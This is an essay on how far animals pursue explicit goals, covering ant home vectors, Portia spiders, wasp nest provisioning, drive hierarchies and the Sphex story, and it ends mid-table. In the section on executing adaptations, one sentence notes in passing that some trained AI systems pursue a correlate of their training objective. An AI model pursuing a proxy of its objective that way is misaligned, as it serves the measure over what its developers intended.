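The methyl tags represent the recent past, not food or a place. They restore enzyme activity to a level that is something like a set point, but a cell can be at that level anywhere, with or without food. If an experimenter removed the gradient, the cell would soon wander at random, with no record of where the food had been. If the concentration rose everywhere at once, as in Macnab and Koshland's experiment, the cell would swim on as if it were getting closer to food.

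Bacteria can also drift up a gradient without the tags. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* describes *E. coli* without the enzyme that adds them. These cells didn't drift up a gradient, but a line that evolved from them in the laboratory did. The evolved cells' runs were longer on the way up, although the cells still lacked the usual short-term adaptation. An observer who recorded only where the cells ended up would see much the same goal in the normal and evolved bacteria.

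### Ants that store the way home

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* searches for dead insects on North African salt pans, which have almost no landmarks. It may wander more than 100 metres from its nest, but when it finds food it runs home in a nearly straight line. It does this by *path integration*, keeping a running record of its distance and direction from the nest. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) calls this record the home vector.

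Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north. Its home vector is now 30 metres west and 40 metres south, a straight line of 50 metres. If it walks another 10 metres west, the vector changes to 20 metres west and 40 metres south, or about 45 metres. The ant doesn't need to remember the route, only the current vector. It judges direction mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. The arithmetic describes what the ant has to keep track of, but its brain may represent this in some other form.

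To test how the ants measure distance, researchers in Tunisia changed the length of their legs. They trained ants to walk along a channel to a feeder 10 metres from the nest, caught them there and released them in a longer channel alongside. An ant released this way runs towards home, then paces back and forth around the place where the nest should be. Before the release, the researchers glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and shortened the legs of others by removing their feet or the lower half of their shins. They later tested the same ants again, after the ants had walked out to the feeder on their altered legs. Each group contained 25 ants.

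| Legs | Where ants searched just after the change | Where they searched after walking out on the altered legs |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | – |
| Feet removed | 6.95 m | 9.55 m |
| Shins cut in half | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The ants seem to measure distance by their strides. Those on stilts walked too far, those with shortened legs stopped too soon, and the error disappeared when the ants made both journeys on the same legs. But the errors were larger than the change in stride length would explain. Judging by high-speed films of their strides, the ants on stilts should have gone 31.5 per cent too far, but they went 50 per cent too far. The ants with shortened legs also stopped earlier than expected. The ants may also use another cue, such as how fast the ground seems to move past, although earlier experiments had found that this plays only a small part.

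An ant follows its home vector even when this leads it away from its nest. Voegeli and colleagues report that when experimenters carry ants from a feeder straight to their own nest entrance, the ants don't go in but hurry away in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder. The vector returns to zero only once an ant is inside the nest.

Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026), in *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, released ants half a metre downwind of their own nest, in the plume of carbon dioxide that normally leads them to the entrance. Over 90 per cent of the ants that still had 10 metres of their run home left ignored the plume and ran off, while 97 per cent of those that had already run the full distance followed it. Ignoring the plume can save an ant's life, because other colonies' nests also give off carbon dioxide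 and their residents attack strangers. Some ants spent two hours in the sun before the test. The exposure killed 14 of them, and 76 per cent of the survivors still ran past their own nest.

A vector of the same length can have different effects depending on whether an ant is heading home or searching. An ant that fails to find its nest searches in widening loops and builds up a new vector that points back to where the nest should be. When Spehr and colleagues tested ants whose search had taken them 10 metres from that point, 70 per cent still followed the plume.

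Ants can also use stored vectors in new ways. Voegeli and colleagues trained ants to visit two feeders in separate channels, 4.1 metres apart, and then removed both. The channel walls hid any landmarks. Of 60 ants that looked for one feeder and failed to find it, 40 made their first turn on the side where the other had been, though they had never walked directly between the two. Ants that knew only one feeder searched about equally on both sides.

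The home vector comes close to an explicit goal because it is an inner state that represents the distance and direction of a place, and the ant uses it to choose its heading. If the ants had simply been following the scent of home, those released beside their nest would have gone in. Instead, they ran away from it, like a salmon setting off for a stream that has dried up.

The evidence from ants is mostly behavioural, but work on fruit flies comes closer to finding such a state in the brain. According to *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, one group of neurons tracks the direction a fly is facing, and another, the FC2 cells, tracks the direction it is trying to go. A further group compares the two signals and turns the fly to reduce the difference. When researchers artificially activated FC2 cells, the flies walked in directions the researchers had chosen.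 *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* reports that when a fly has left an odour plume, FC2 cells signal the direction of the plume's edge before the fly turns back. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* explains how the same kind of comparison could support path integration and long-distance migration.

None of this requires deliberation. An ant with a home vector has one heading to follow, and these experiments give no evidence that it considers others before it sets off.

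### Spiders that go out of sight of their prey

Spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders, including some that can kill them, and often approach by an indirect route. *Scene analysis in the natural environment* describes an experiment in which researchers put prey in one of two trays, each of which a spider could reach only by climbing a bent metal rod. The spider pointed its main eyes at one object after another from a pedestal. It then climbed down to the ground, where it could no longer see the prey, and walked to the correct rod, even when this took it away from the prey.

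A simple rule for looking around might produce this behavior, even though it looks like planning. Under this rule, the spider looks at the prey and then moves its gaze along whatever the prey is sitting on. If its gaze reaches a gap, it looks back at the prey and tries again. When it finds an unbroken path, it walks to the near end. A spider that followed this rule would choose the correct rod without picturing itself on the route or comparing the two routes. Once it had climbed down, it would need to remember only where to start.

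Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested what a *Portia* spider does when its prey is gone. Each spider stood on a tower from which it could see two boxes, one containing lures made from dead spiders and the other containing pieces of leaf. A separate walkway led to each box, and the apparatus was surrounded by water, which *Portia* avoids. After the spider left the tower, the experimenters emptied both boxes. Of the spiders that chose a walkway, 251 took the one to the box that had held the lures and 15 took the other. Each spider had a single trial and no training. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reviews this and related experiments.

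Braitenberg's vehicle would fail this test, because it needs the lamp to stay on. The spiders must have stored something before they climbed down. But the result doesn't rule out the scanning rule, since a spider could follow the rule from the top of the tower and then remember which walkway to take.

Other experiments by Cross and Jackson suggest that *Portia* stores more than a starting point. In one, a spider approached a lure, which a shutter then hid for 90 seconds. The spiders were less likely to attack if the lure had changed to a different species or colour, but turning the same lure round made no clear difference. In another, the number of prey changed while the spider was climbing a tower with opaque walls. Spiders that had seen one prey item and now found two, or the reverse, were less likely to finish the detour. They also reacted to changes between two and three, but not to changes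 between three and four or between three and six. Some had last seen the prey up to 21 minutes earlier.

*Portia* spiders seem to remember both where to go and what prey to expect there, while a desert ant's home vector records only the location. The spiders weren't just wary of anything new, since rearranging the prey or changing its size had no clear effect.

Cross and colleagues argue that *Portia* may be what Dennett called a Popperian creature, an animal that works out solutions internally before acting on them. There is good evidence that the spider stores a record, but weaker evidence that it compares routes. Researchers could test this by showing a spider two complete routes to the same prey and, after it had climbed down, blocking the one it chose. A spider that had stored only a starting point would have to go back and look again, while one that had stored both routes could go straight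 to the other.

Some of *Portia*'s flexibility requires the spider to remember only what it just tried and whether it worked. Experimenters put spiders on an island in a tray of water, which they could try to leave by leaping or swimming. The experimenters decided in advance which method would work, and made waves to push the spider forward or back. Spiders that succeeded usually repeated the method, and those that failed usually switched.

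### Is efficient search evidence of a goal?

All these systems, from the vehicle to the spider, can find things faster than they would by moving at random. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose measuring this advantage and treating it as a measure of intelligence:

K = log₁₀(cost of a random search ÷ cost of the organism's search)

Efficiency can be measured by the time, energy or anything else that the search uses up. If K is 0, the organism does no better than chance, and each additional point means it searches ten times more efficiently.

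The amoeba *Dictyostelium* moves towards a chemical signal 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. By one estimate, reaching it by random movement would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, but the amoeba takes about 100 seconds. This is a 150- to 200-fold advantage, so K, the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, is between 2.18 and 2.30. A different standard formula for the random walk halves the estimated time and lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00.

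Their other example has a much larger K. Barium chloride destroys the heads of planarian flatworms, but within 37 days the worms grow new heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 of their gene transcripts change in activity. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm needs the right combination of ten of these, and that 100,000 cells each try one combination at random every 30 hours. At that rate, trying every combination would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

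The figure of 21 depends heavily on the imagined random search. If five genes were enough instead of ten, K would be about 8.6. If a million different combinations worked equally well, K would fall by roughly another 6. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K is only as good as the random search used to calculate it, and they consider their own assumptions conservative. But nobody knows how many combinations would work, so the figure reflects those assumptions more than it reflects the worm.

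K depends on the task, even when a single organism behaves in exactly the same way. At 1.7 micrometres per second, the bacterium in the earlier example takes about 600 seconds to climb a millimetre. Random swimming would take about 2,000 seconds by the formula used for the amoeba, so K is about 0.5. Over a centimetre, the times are 6,000 and 200,000 seconds, and K is about 1.5.

*E. coli*'s performance can be compared with that of an ideal cell as well as with random movement. According to *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), the bacterium climbs gradients at close to the highest speed possible with the information it has, but it gets far less information than the molecules reaching it could provide, mostly because of noise in its own signalling. In simulations described in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), an ideal cell that used all the available information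 drifted a few times faster. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) questions whether this means the real cell performs poorly, because under some conditions the drift doesn't depend on noise in the incoming signal.

Efficiency isn't good evidence of a goal, whichever yardstick researchers choose. Someone must decide what counts as success before calculating K, so the goal is already assumed in the calculation. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom much faster than it would by moving at random, yet Nagel denied that it had a goal. Conversely, if an experimenter puts an ant down beside its nest, the ant runs away, so its K for reaching the nest would probably be negative, even though this is the behaviour that best reveals its stored goal.

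Chis-Ciure and Levin don't claim that K detects goals, and they accept that a high K is not the same as cognition in the demanding sense. They also describe a flatworm experiment that bears more directly on goals. A piece cut from the middle of a flatworm normally grows one head. Researchers changed the pattern of electrical voltages across the bodies of some worms. These worms still looked normal, with one head each, but when they were cut, the pieces grew two heads, and did so again after later cuts. Chis-Ciure and Levin interpret the voltage pattern as a stored representation of the body the worm will build if injured.

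If changing an inner state changes the end result, that is stronger evidence of an explicit goal than efficiency is, but it isn't quite enough. Swapping the wires in one of Braitenberg's vehicles also changes where it ends up, and the wires don't represent anything. The system must also use the state to guide what it does, for example by comparing it with the present situation. Researchers have traced that comparison from one group of neurons to the next in the fruit fly. Chis-Ciure and Levin think the worm's cells do something similar, because the cells stop growing and remodelling once the body matches the pattern, but the two-headed worms alone don't prove it.

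## How drives and moods put behaviour in order

A desert ant's home vector determines which way it runs to get home, but not whether it heads home, looks for food or fights. Animals have several needs and only one body, so they can't act on every need at once. Motivational states, such as hunger or readiness to breed, do much to determine which need comes first. They can arrange behaviour into ends and means even if the animal doesn't represent the arrangement.

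### Tinbergen's hierarchy of instincts

The best-known account is in *The Study of Instinct* (1951) by Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, the study of animal behaviour in natural conditions. It describes how the male three-spined stickleback breeds. As the days lengthen in spring, the fish enters a reproductive state and swims to shallow water. Once it finds a suitable spot with plants, it becomes ready to fight, build a nest, court females and look after eggs, though it doesn't yet do any of these. A red-bellied male entering the territory sets off fighting, and a female swollen with eggs sets off courtship. When fighting, the stickleback bites an opponent that bites and chases one that flees.

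Each state makes a set of narrower states available, and what the fish meets determines which one it enters. Outside the breeding season, a red belly has little effect. Tinbergen supposed that a chain of centres in the nervous system selects the state. *P1 interneurons promote a persistent internal state that enhances inter-male aggression* (2015) describes the supposed order of decisions, in which an animal decides first between defence against predators and reproduction, then between mating and fighting, and finally between threatening and attacking. According to *Neural Control of Action Selection Among Innate Behaviors* (2022), centres at the same stage inhibit one another.

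The stickleback bites because it is in a fighting state and another fish has bitten it. An observer could describe this behaviour as a plan in which the fish bites to drive off rivals, drives them off to keep its territory, and keeps the territory to breed, but the fish need not represent any of these relations. Fighting is subordinate to reproduction in its nervous system presumably because males built this way left more offspring.

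Tinbergen's scheme doesn't explain how the strength of a state affects behaviour. Konrad Lorenz, another founder of ethology, proposed that a drive builds up inside the animal like water behind a dam, and that performing the behaviour releases it. *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough* (2023) reports that scientists have largely discarded this idea, although animals do make up for some missed behaviours, such as dust-bathing in chickens and lying down in cows. Tinbergen's book also treated instinct as something like a hydraulic mechanism. According to *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* (Beer, 2020), critics objected that the model assumed innateness and was physiologically implausible, and Tinbergen largely conceded.

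The hierarchical model of behaviour has held up better than the hydraulic one. *P1 interneurons promote a persistent internal state that enhances inter-male aggression* acknowledges that experimental support for the hierarchical model has been limited, but describes a small cluster of neurons in male fruit flies that can trigger both fighting and courtship, as the model predicts for a higher centre for reproduction. After researchers briefly activated these neurons, the males stayed readier to fight for minutes.

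*Flexibility of neural circuits regulating mating behaviors in mice and flies* (2022) describes a rival view, in which a reproductive circuit works more like a thermostat, computing the gap between the animal's needs and its current state. If that is right, the circuit contains something close to an explicit goal, whereas a centre of Tinbergen's kind only has to be switched on.

### Digger wasps with several nests

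Tinbergen's student Gerard Baerends studied a digger wasp of the genus *Ammophila*, which feeds its larvae on paralysed caterpillars. Baerends and van Roon marked wasps with dots of paint and watched a six-metre strip of heath from eight in the morning until six in the evening (*Waarnemingen over de levenswijze van de kleine rupsendooder*, 1938). Each wasp looked after at least three nests at once.

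On 18 July 1937, a wasp that Baerends and van Roon called R brought a caterpillar to one nest at 10.55 and sealed the nest thoroughly. At 11.40 she began to dig a new nest. At 14.29 she opened another, where she had laid an egg three days earlier, and closed it two minutes later without having brought anything. At 16.08 she came back to that nest with a caterpillar. Baerends and van Roon suspected that visits like the one at 14.29 were checks on whether a larva needed more food, but they thought it much too early to say so.

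Adriaanse and Baerends (1944), in *Het raadsel van de kleine rupsendooder*, report Baerends's finding that the wasp looks after each nest in three phases. In the first, she digs the nest, brings one caterpillar and lays an egg. The second begins when she returns without prey, and she often then brings up to three caterpillars. In the third, she again visits without prey, then brings three to seven caterpillars and seals the nest for good. Between phases she works on her other nests.

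Baerends wanted to find out what the visits without prey were for. He replaced real nests with plaster ones that opened easily, which let him change what a wasp would find on her next visit. He made the swap when a wasp came home with a caterpillar, because her urge to enter was strongest then. The wasps went on feeding their larvae normally as long as the ground around the entrance looked the same.

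| Change before a visit without prey | What the wasp did next |
|---|---|
| Larva removed, or replaced by an egg | Brought no more food |
| Egg replaced by a young larva | Began the light feeding, sometimes unusually early |
| Egg replaced by an older larva | Skipped to the heavy feeding |
| Stored caterpillars removed | Often brought more than any wasp had in natural conditions |
| Caterpillars added | Often stopped unusually early |
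| Cocoon, or a larva spinning one, put in | Sealed the nest for good |

The same changes made no difference if the wasp was already carrying a caterpillar on her next visit. She might then bring four caterpillars in a row to a nest with no larva and seal the nest, even when the experimenters removed each caterpillar after delivery. The exception was the visit on which she would normally lay her egg. If she found a larva then, she postponed laying and fed it according to its age. Otherwise, a single inspection started a whole phase and set its size.

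Adriaanse and Baerends admitted they had no idea how this was possible. Perhaps the wasp stores something like the number of caterpillars to bring, which would be close to an explicit goal. Or perhaps the inspection raises a drive that weakens a little with every delivery, in which case no inner state would have to represent the finished job. The plaster nests can't distinguish these possibilities, but they do show that during a phase the wasp isn't regulating the larva's food supply as a thermostat regulates temperature. If she were, the missing caterpillars would have made her bring more.

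Baerends explained the wasp's behaviour by a hierarchy of moods, or *Stimmungen*. According to Keijzer's summary in *The Sphex story* (2013), an animal in a given mood performs only the actions that belong to that mood. A low-level mood leaves few options, and Baerends used this to explain why wasps inspect a burrow repeatedly when someone keeps moving their prey. Adriaanse and Baerends offered a simple rule for how a wasp moves between nests. After finishing a phase, she inspects another of her nests, and she digs a new one only when none of the old ones prompts her to bring food.

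A new experiment supports the importance of inspection. Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, offered caterpillars to 277 *Ammophila pubescens* wasps at their burrows. Of 25 wasps about to inspect a nest, 22 refused the caterpillar, while 21 of 25 that had just finished inspecting, often less than a minute later, took it. The closed burrow can't fully explain the refusals, since 19 of 33 wasps that had arrived to deliver prey accepted an extra caterpillar before opening their burrows.

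Oi and colleagues argue that a wasp's willingness to take prey depends on what she learns in the nest and isn't fixed by the phase she is in. That fits Baerends's moods if a mood can change within a minute. It fits less well with a slow bodily cycle in which egg-laying and feeding alternate. Oi and colleagues dissected 34 wasps and found no significant difference between phases in the size of the largest egg cell, although they couldn't rule out changes in hormones.

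Wasps also rely on memory to choose between nests. Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling* reports a field study in which Jeremy Field and colleagues found that mothers remember up to nine nests and feed their young in order of age without checking them all again. Only 1.5 per cent of 1,293 deliveries went to other females' nests. Mothers were more likely to feed their young out of order when they had more of them, or when one had died. If the experimenters provided a larger first caterpillar, the mother waited longer before bringing more, but she decided this by inspecting the larva, not by remembering the caterpillar's size.

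Field told the University of Exeter that a person would manage such a schedule by thinking back to what they had already done, and that nobody yet knows how the wasps do it. The wasps may not need a schedule. If a wasp always went next to the oldest larva still waiting for food, she would feed her larvae in the same order, though she would have to remember where each nest was and which came first.

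### Hungry and thirsty at once

A drive can put behaviour in order only if it keeps control long enough for the animal or agent to get something done. This is difficult when two needs are almost equally strong.

Suppose an animal has a hunger of 10 and a thirst of 9. Each minute of eating lowers its hunger by 1, and each minute of drinking lowers its thirst by 1. It ignores any need below a threshold of 2. Food and water are two minutes' walk apart. For simplicity, neither need grows while the animal does something else.

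If the animal always attends to its greater need, it dithers between food and water. It eats for two minutes, until its hunger is 8 and its thirst is still 9. It then walks to the water, drinks for two minutes, until its thirst is 7, and walks back. By the time both needs have fallen to 1, it has spent 17 minutes eating and drinking and another 16 minutes making eight trips between food and water.

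Now suppose the active drive inhibits the other by 4 points. While the animal eats, its thirst counts as 5 instead of 9, so it keeps eating for six minutes, until its hunger is 4. It walks to the water, and now its hunger counts as 0. It drinks for eight minutes, until its thirst drops below the threshold and stops inhibiting its hunger. Then it walks back and eats for three more minutes. It has again spent 17 minutes eating and drinking, but only 4 minutes walking.

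Because of the inhibition, what the animal does next depends on what it is already doing. With a hunger of 6 and a thirst of 7, it keeps eating if it is eating and keeps drinking if it is drinking. Engineers call this *hysteresis*, and they build it into thermostats so that the heating doesn't switch on and off every few seconds. Two drives that suppress each other are enough to produce it, although in an animal it can look like commitment to a task. Too much inhibition would be dangerous, since the animal might keep eating while badly dehydrated.

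Real animals stick to one need for a while. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023), Richman, Ticea and colleagues let mice that were both hungry and thirsty choose between food and water at equal distances. The mice chose the same thing several times in a row, then switched at partly random times. Activity across many parts of the brain reflected whether a mouse was currently seeking food or water.

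Experiments on fruit fly neurons that trigger both fighting and courtship suggest how one drive can shut out another. Weak activation of these neurons made males fight, while strong activation suppressed fighting and made them extend a wing, as they do when singing to a female. When the strong activation ended, the wing extension stopped and the fighting resumed.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that seeking a reward and enjoying it depend on partly separate brain systems. *Wanting*, in his sense, is the pull that makes an animal approach a reward and work for it. *Liking* is the pleasure reaction to the reward itself. Neither has to be conscious. Researchers gauge liking from facial expressions, since rats, like human babies, stick out their tongues at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

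Berridge and colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine left in the brain's reward areas would starve with food in front of them, yet reacted normally to sugar on their tongues. Conversely, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus could make rats eat far more without any sign that they liked the food better. A drive can therefore move an animal towards something even when the prospect of pleasure is not the cause.

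A later experiment shows how quickly a bodily state can change what an animal wants. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that when a certain metal lever appeared, a solution as salty as the Dead Sea would flow into their mouths. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. Robinson and Berridge then gave them injections that made their bodies severely short of sodium, which they had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it. They had not tasted the salt since the injections, so they could not have learned that they might now like it.

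If the rats had stored only a bad value for the lever, they would have kept avoiding it. They must have stored something about what the lever signalled, and their need for salt must have immediately changed how they valued that outcome. The procedure is roughly the reverse of outcome devaluation, a test that makes a reward unattractive. But the experiment is poor evidence that the rats were reasoning about how to get salt. Gnawing the lever had never produced any, so a rat that understood the apparatus would have had little reason to do it.

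Asian Scientist's *Bumblebees Make 'Yum' And 'Eww' Faces, Study Finds* (2026) describes an attempt by Yonghe Zhou and colleagues to separate wanting from liking in an insect. Bumblebees keep flicking out their tongues after swallowing sugar solution, while salty or bitter solutions make them shake their heads and wipe their mouths. The researchers made sugar less attractive by mixing it with salt, by testing bees that were nearly full, or by offering a weak solution straight after a rich one. The bees almost always drank but rarely flicked their tongues afterwards.

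Zhou and colleagues also dabbed chemicals onto the bees' bodies. Dopamine and octopamine made the bees more eager to feed but didn't affect the tongue-flicking. Anandamide, which is related to pleasure in mammals, increased the flicking. The tests on nearly full bees suggest that the flicking is more than a fixed reflex to sweetness, but fullness might also dampen a reflex. The flicking could therefore reflect how the bee's nervous system rates the food, without any pleasure. According to Asian Scientist, the researchers are careful not to claim that bees feel pleasure as people do.

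### How a hierarchy of drives differs from a plan

A hierarchy of drives has much in common with a deliberative goal hierarchy. In both, a broad end limits which narrower ones are active, and the agent can reach the broad end by different means. Both also persist through interruptions. Wasp R, for example, left one nest to dig another and returned to the first when it needed attention.

A hierarchy of drives lacks any representation of why one step serves another. Someone who stores food for a child knows what it is for, so they buy more if a thief takes it and stop if the child moves out. The wasp also responds to missing food and missing larvae, but only when she inspects the nest. In the middle of a phase, she will seal a nest that contains neither. There is also no evidence that she can invent a new step to help the larva.

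An animal with competing drives can act on the stronger one without deliberating. The hungry and thirsty animal in the example compares only the present strength of its needs. It doesn't consider what would happen if it drank first, and it would behave the same way if the water were about to dry up. The salt-deprived rats are a harder case, because they combined a new need with what they had learned about a cue. But they only had to react to the lever in front of them, which didn't require comparing different courses of action.

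### Goals that people may not notice

None of these experiments can show whether an animal is aware of its goal, because animals can't report it. People can, and some psychologists have tried to give people goals without their noticing. In *The Automated Will*, Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2001) asked participants to find words hidden in a puzzle. Some participants' words included "win", "strive" and "achieve", while the rest had only neutral words. Everyone then did more puzzles, and those who had seen the achievement words did better.

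In another experiment by Bargh and colleagues, a voice over an intercom told participants to stop while a hidden camera recorded them. Of those who had seen achievement words in the first task, 57 per cent kept working, compared with 22 per cent of the others. When questioned afterwards, participants did not seem to realise that the first task had influenced them. Bargh and colleagues concluded that the words had activated a goal of performing well, which people pursued without knowing it.

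This conclusion goes too far even if the results are right. Someone doing a word puzzle is already consciously trying to find words. The participants may not have known what made them try harder, but they could still have been aware of trying.

The results themselves are also doubtful. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated the puzzle experiment with 98 people and found no benefit from the achievement words; if anything, the difference went the other way. They tried again with 66 people and a five-minute delay, which Bargh and colleagues had found to strengthen the effect, and again found no effect.

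*From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) offers some evidence for goal priming. It combined 133 studies of how incidental words affect behaviour and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation, with little sign that selective publication had inflated it. But any flaws the studies share would also affect their average, so direct replications are a better test.

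*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 close replications of studies on goal priming and related effects. Of the 18 replications that involved an author of the original study, 12 found a significant effect in the original direction. None of the 52 by independent teams did, and their average effect was almost exactly zero. Priming experiments are therefore weak evidence that people pursue goals without being aware of them, though people may well do so.

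## The animal's goal and the function of its behaviour

A drive can keep an animal working for something that doesn't benefit it. In Baerends's experiments, wasps kept carrying caterpillars to nests with no larva inside, although the behaviour presumably evolved because it fed larvae. What steers a behaviour is therefore distinct from why natural selection favoured it. In natural conditions, behaviour that satisfies the drive usually also serves its evolved function, so it takes an experiment or an unusual environment to separate the two.

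### Plankton and light

Structures such as a stag's antlers can have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is, because they are not activities. When an activity has both, the two often seem to be the same. Okasha points out that it makes almost no difference whether a biologist calls attracting mates the function or the goal of a bird's dance.

The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that an animal's goal can differ from the function of its behaviour. His example was freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright thought their goal was to keep the light around them roughly constant, which biologists could check with artificial lights. He thought the function of the movement was to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

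Okasha accepts the distinction but corrects the biology. Light is the plankton's main cue, but oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit. The leading hypothesis is that moving up and down helps them avoid predators. Wright could be right about the cue and wrong about the benefit because the two claims need different evidence. Biologists can test what the plankton respond to by putting a lamp above a tank, even if the tank contains no predators. To find out how the response benefits the plankton, they have to know how plankton would fare without it.

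The corrected example may be a less clear case than Wright's own version. Okasha argues that if a behaviour leads to a goal and the goal leads to some further advantage, then reaching the goal is an advantage too. A bird's dance attracts a mate and so leads to offspring, and biologists decide partly by convention which of these effects to call the function. They can always choose the one that is also the goal. Function and goal have to differ only when the goal merely accompanies the advantage without leading to it. If the plankton's predators hunt by sight, dim water itself protects the plankton, so reaching it helps keep them safe. But bright light is only a sign of danger if the predators simply stay near the surface by day.

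Artificial objects can separate a cue from its benefit more clearly. Tinbergen offered an oystercatcher, a shore bird, a model egg far larger than its own, and the bird tried to sit on the model rather than its real egg. Ethologists call such an object a *supernormal stimulus* because it produces a stronger response than the natural object. Sitting on eggs evolved because it hatches chicks, but the model could never hatch. Oystercatchers had never encountered eggs that large, so a preference for bigger eggs had presumably done their ancestors little harm.

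The experiment shows that the bird was responding to features such as size, not to the prospect of chicks. It doesn't settle how to describe the bird's goal. Perhaps the bird was after the biggest egg, or perhaps it was trying to brood its own egg and picked the wrong one. It is similarly unclear how to describe the goal of the insects that turn their backs to lamps and crash.

### Executing adaptations

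In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that such mismatches follow from how evolution works. Natural selection shaped an animal's adaptations to conditions its ancestors met repeatedly. The conditions of the animal's own life come too late to have shaped them. If the animal behaves adaptively now, it does so because the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to those adaptations.

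One of their examples is how people avoid incest. Inbreeding endangers offspring, partly because it brings harmful recessive genes together. People appear to judge who their close relatives are, at least for this purpose, by how much time they spent together in the first years of life, and they lose sexual interest in those they grew up with. For most of human history, this cue was reliable. But in Israeli kibbutzim (communal settlements), unrelated children grew up together in small groups from a very early age, and they later showed no sexual interest in one another, even though they were suitable partners.

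Nobody assigned kibbutz children to groups at random, and social disapproval might also have discouraged such couples. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, though, we can explain the avoidance without any present benefit. They contrast this with an approach that looks for how every behaviour raises fitness today. A researcher using that approach might suggest that strangers make better partners because they are easier to deceive. Tooby and Cosmides warn that one can always find a benefit by adding enough assumptions.

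LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their summary that organisms are best thought of "as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". The wiki's example is taste. If taste buds were fitness-maximizers, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. Some appetites do change with the body's needs, as the salt-deprived rats showed. But a salt craving responds to one particular shortage, and a rat can have it without any general ability to work out what would help it reproduce.

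The idea that animals maximise their expected number of descendants is a reasonable account of why they have the adaptations they do, but it is misleading about what goes on inside them. One objection is that an animal might execute its adaptations as a way of maximising its descendants, just as a chess computer tries to win by executing instructions. However, a chess program rates positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, and there is no sign that a wasp or an oystercatcher rates its actions by how many descendants they will produce. Even people, who can make such estimates, often use contraception and choose to have small families.

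Tooby and Cosmides write that some psychological mechanisms use feedback to bring about "an internally represented state of the world", which is an explicit goal. But they object to the idea that evolution's apparent goal of spreading genes is also the organism's goal. An animal can pursue a correlate of what its behaviour was selected for, much as some trained AI systems pursue a correlate of their training objective.

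A behaviour may not benefit the animal that performs it. Okasha describes ants infected with a liver fluke, a parasite that must enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening, an infected ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass and clamps itself there with its jaws, which makes a sheep more likely to swallow it. The climb has a reliable endpoint, and its function is to help the fluke reproduce, but it would be odd to conclude that the ant wants to be eaten or that the fluke has a plan. When biologists say what a behaviour is for, they are explaining why it exists, which doesn't require any organism to have that result as a goal.

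### The Sphex story

A story about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* has convinced many people that insects don't really have goals. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told it in 1963 in *The Machinery of the Brain*. A wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in to check again. Wooldridge wrote that she never thinks of pulling it straight in, and that she once repeated the routine forty times. The behaviour reminded him of a computer's subroutines.

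The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent, and contrasted it with human consciousness. Dennett referred to the story for thirty years. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he considered the fear that people are sphexish too, though less obviously, and what this would mean for free will. Other philosophers drew conclusions about the wasp's goals. Peter Carruthers, for example, wrote in 2004 that the wasp appears to have no conception of the overall goal of the sequence.

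Keijzer traced the story to its sources and found that some important details were missing. Wooldridge probably took it from *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. Later in the same paragraph, the book describes an American *Sphex* that eventually dragged her prey straight in. Wooldridge left this out, and didn't name the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who had done the original experiment.

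### What the wasps did

Fabre published his results in 1879. He moved one wasp's cricket about forty times, and she went into the burrow alone every time. The other wasps he tested in that colony were just as persistent. He then tried a second colony of the same species some distance away. After two or three repetitions, a wasp there took hold of the cricket and dragged it straight into her burrow, and her neighbours eventually did the same. The next day, at another site, the wasp he tested never dragged the cricket straight in. Fabre concluded that the persistent wasps were typical and the others were exceptions. He rejected evolution and believed that instincts worked perfectly in natural conditions and failed in artificial ones, which may have influenced his conclusion.

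The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham disagreed with Fabre about how much insects vary. In *Wasps*, they describe repeating his test with a single *Sphex ichneumonea*, a wasp that hunts grasshoppers. On the first day, she went into her nest alone four times after they had moved her prey, and the next time she dragged it straight in. She did the same after four moves the next day and after seven on the last day of the experiment.

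| Who did the test | Wasps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, first colony | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | One wasp repeated the visit about 40 times without changing |
| Fabre, second colony | Same species | One wasp changed after 2 or 3 repeats, and her neighbours changed sooner or later |
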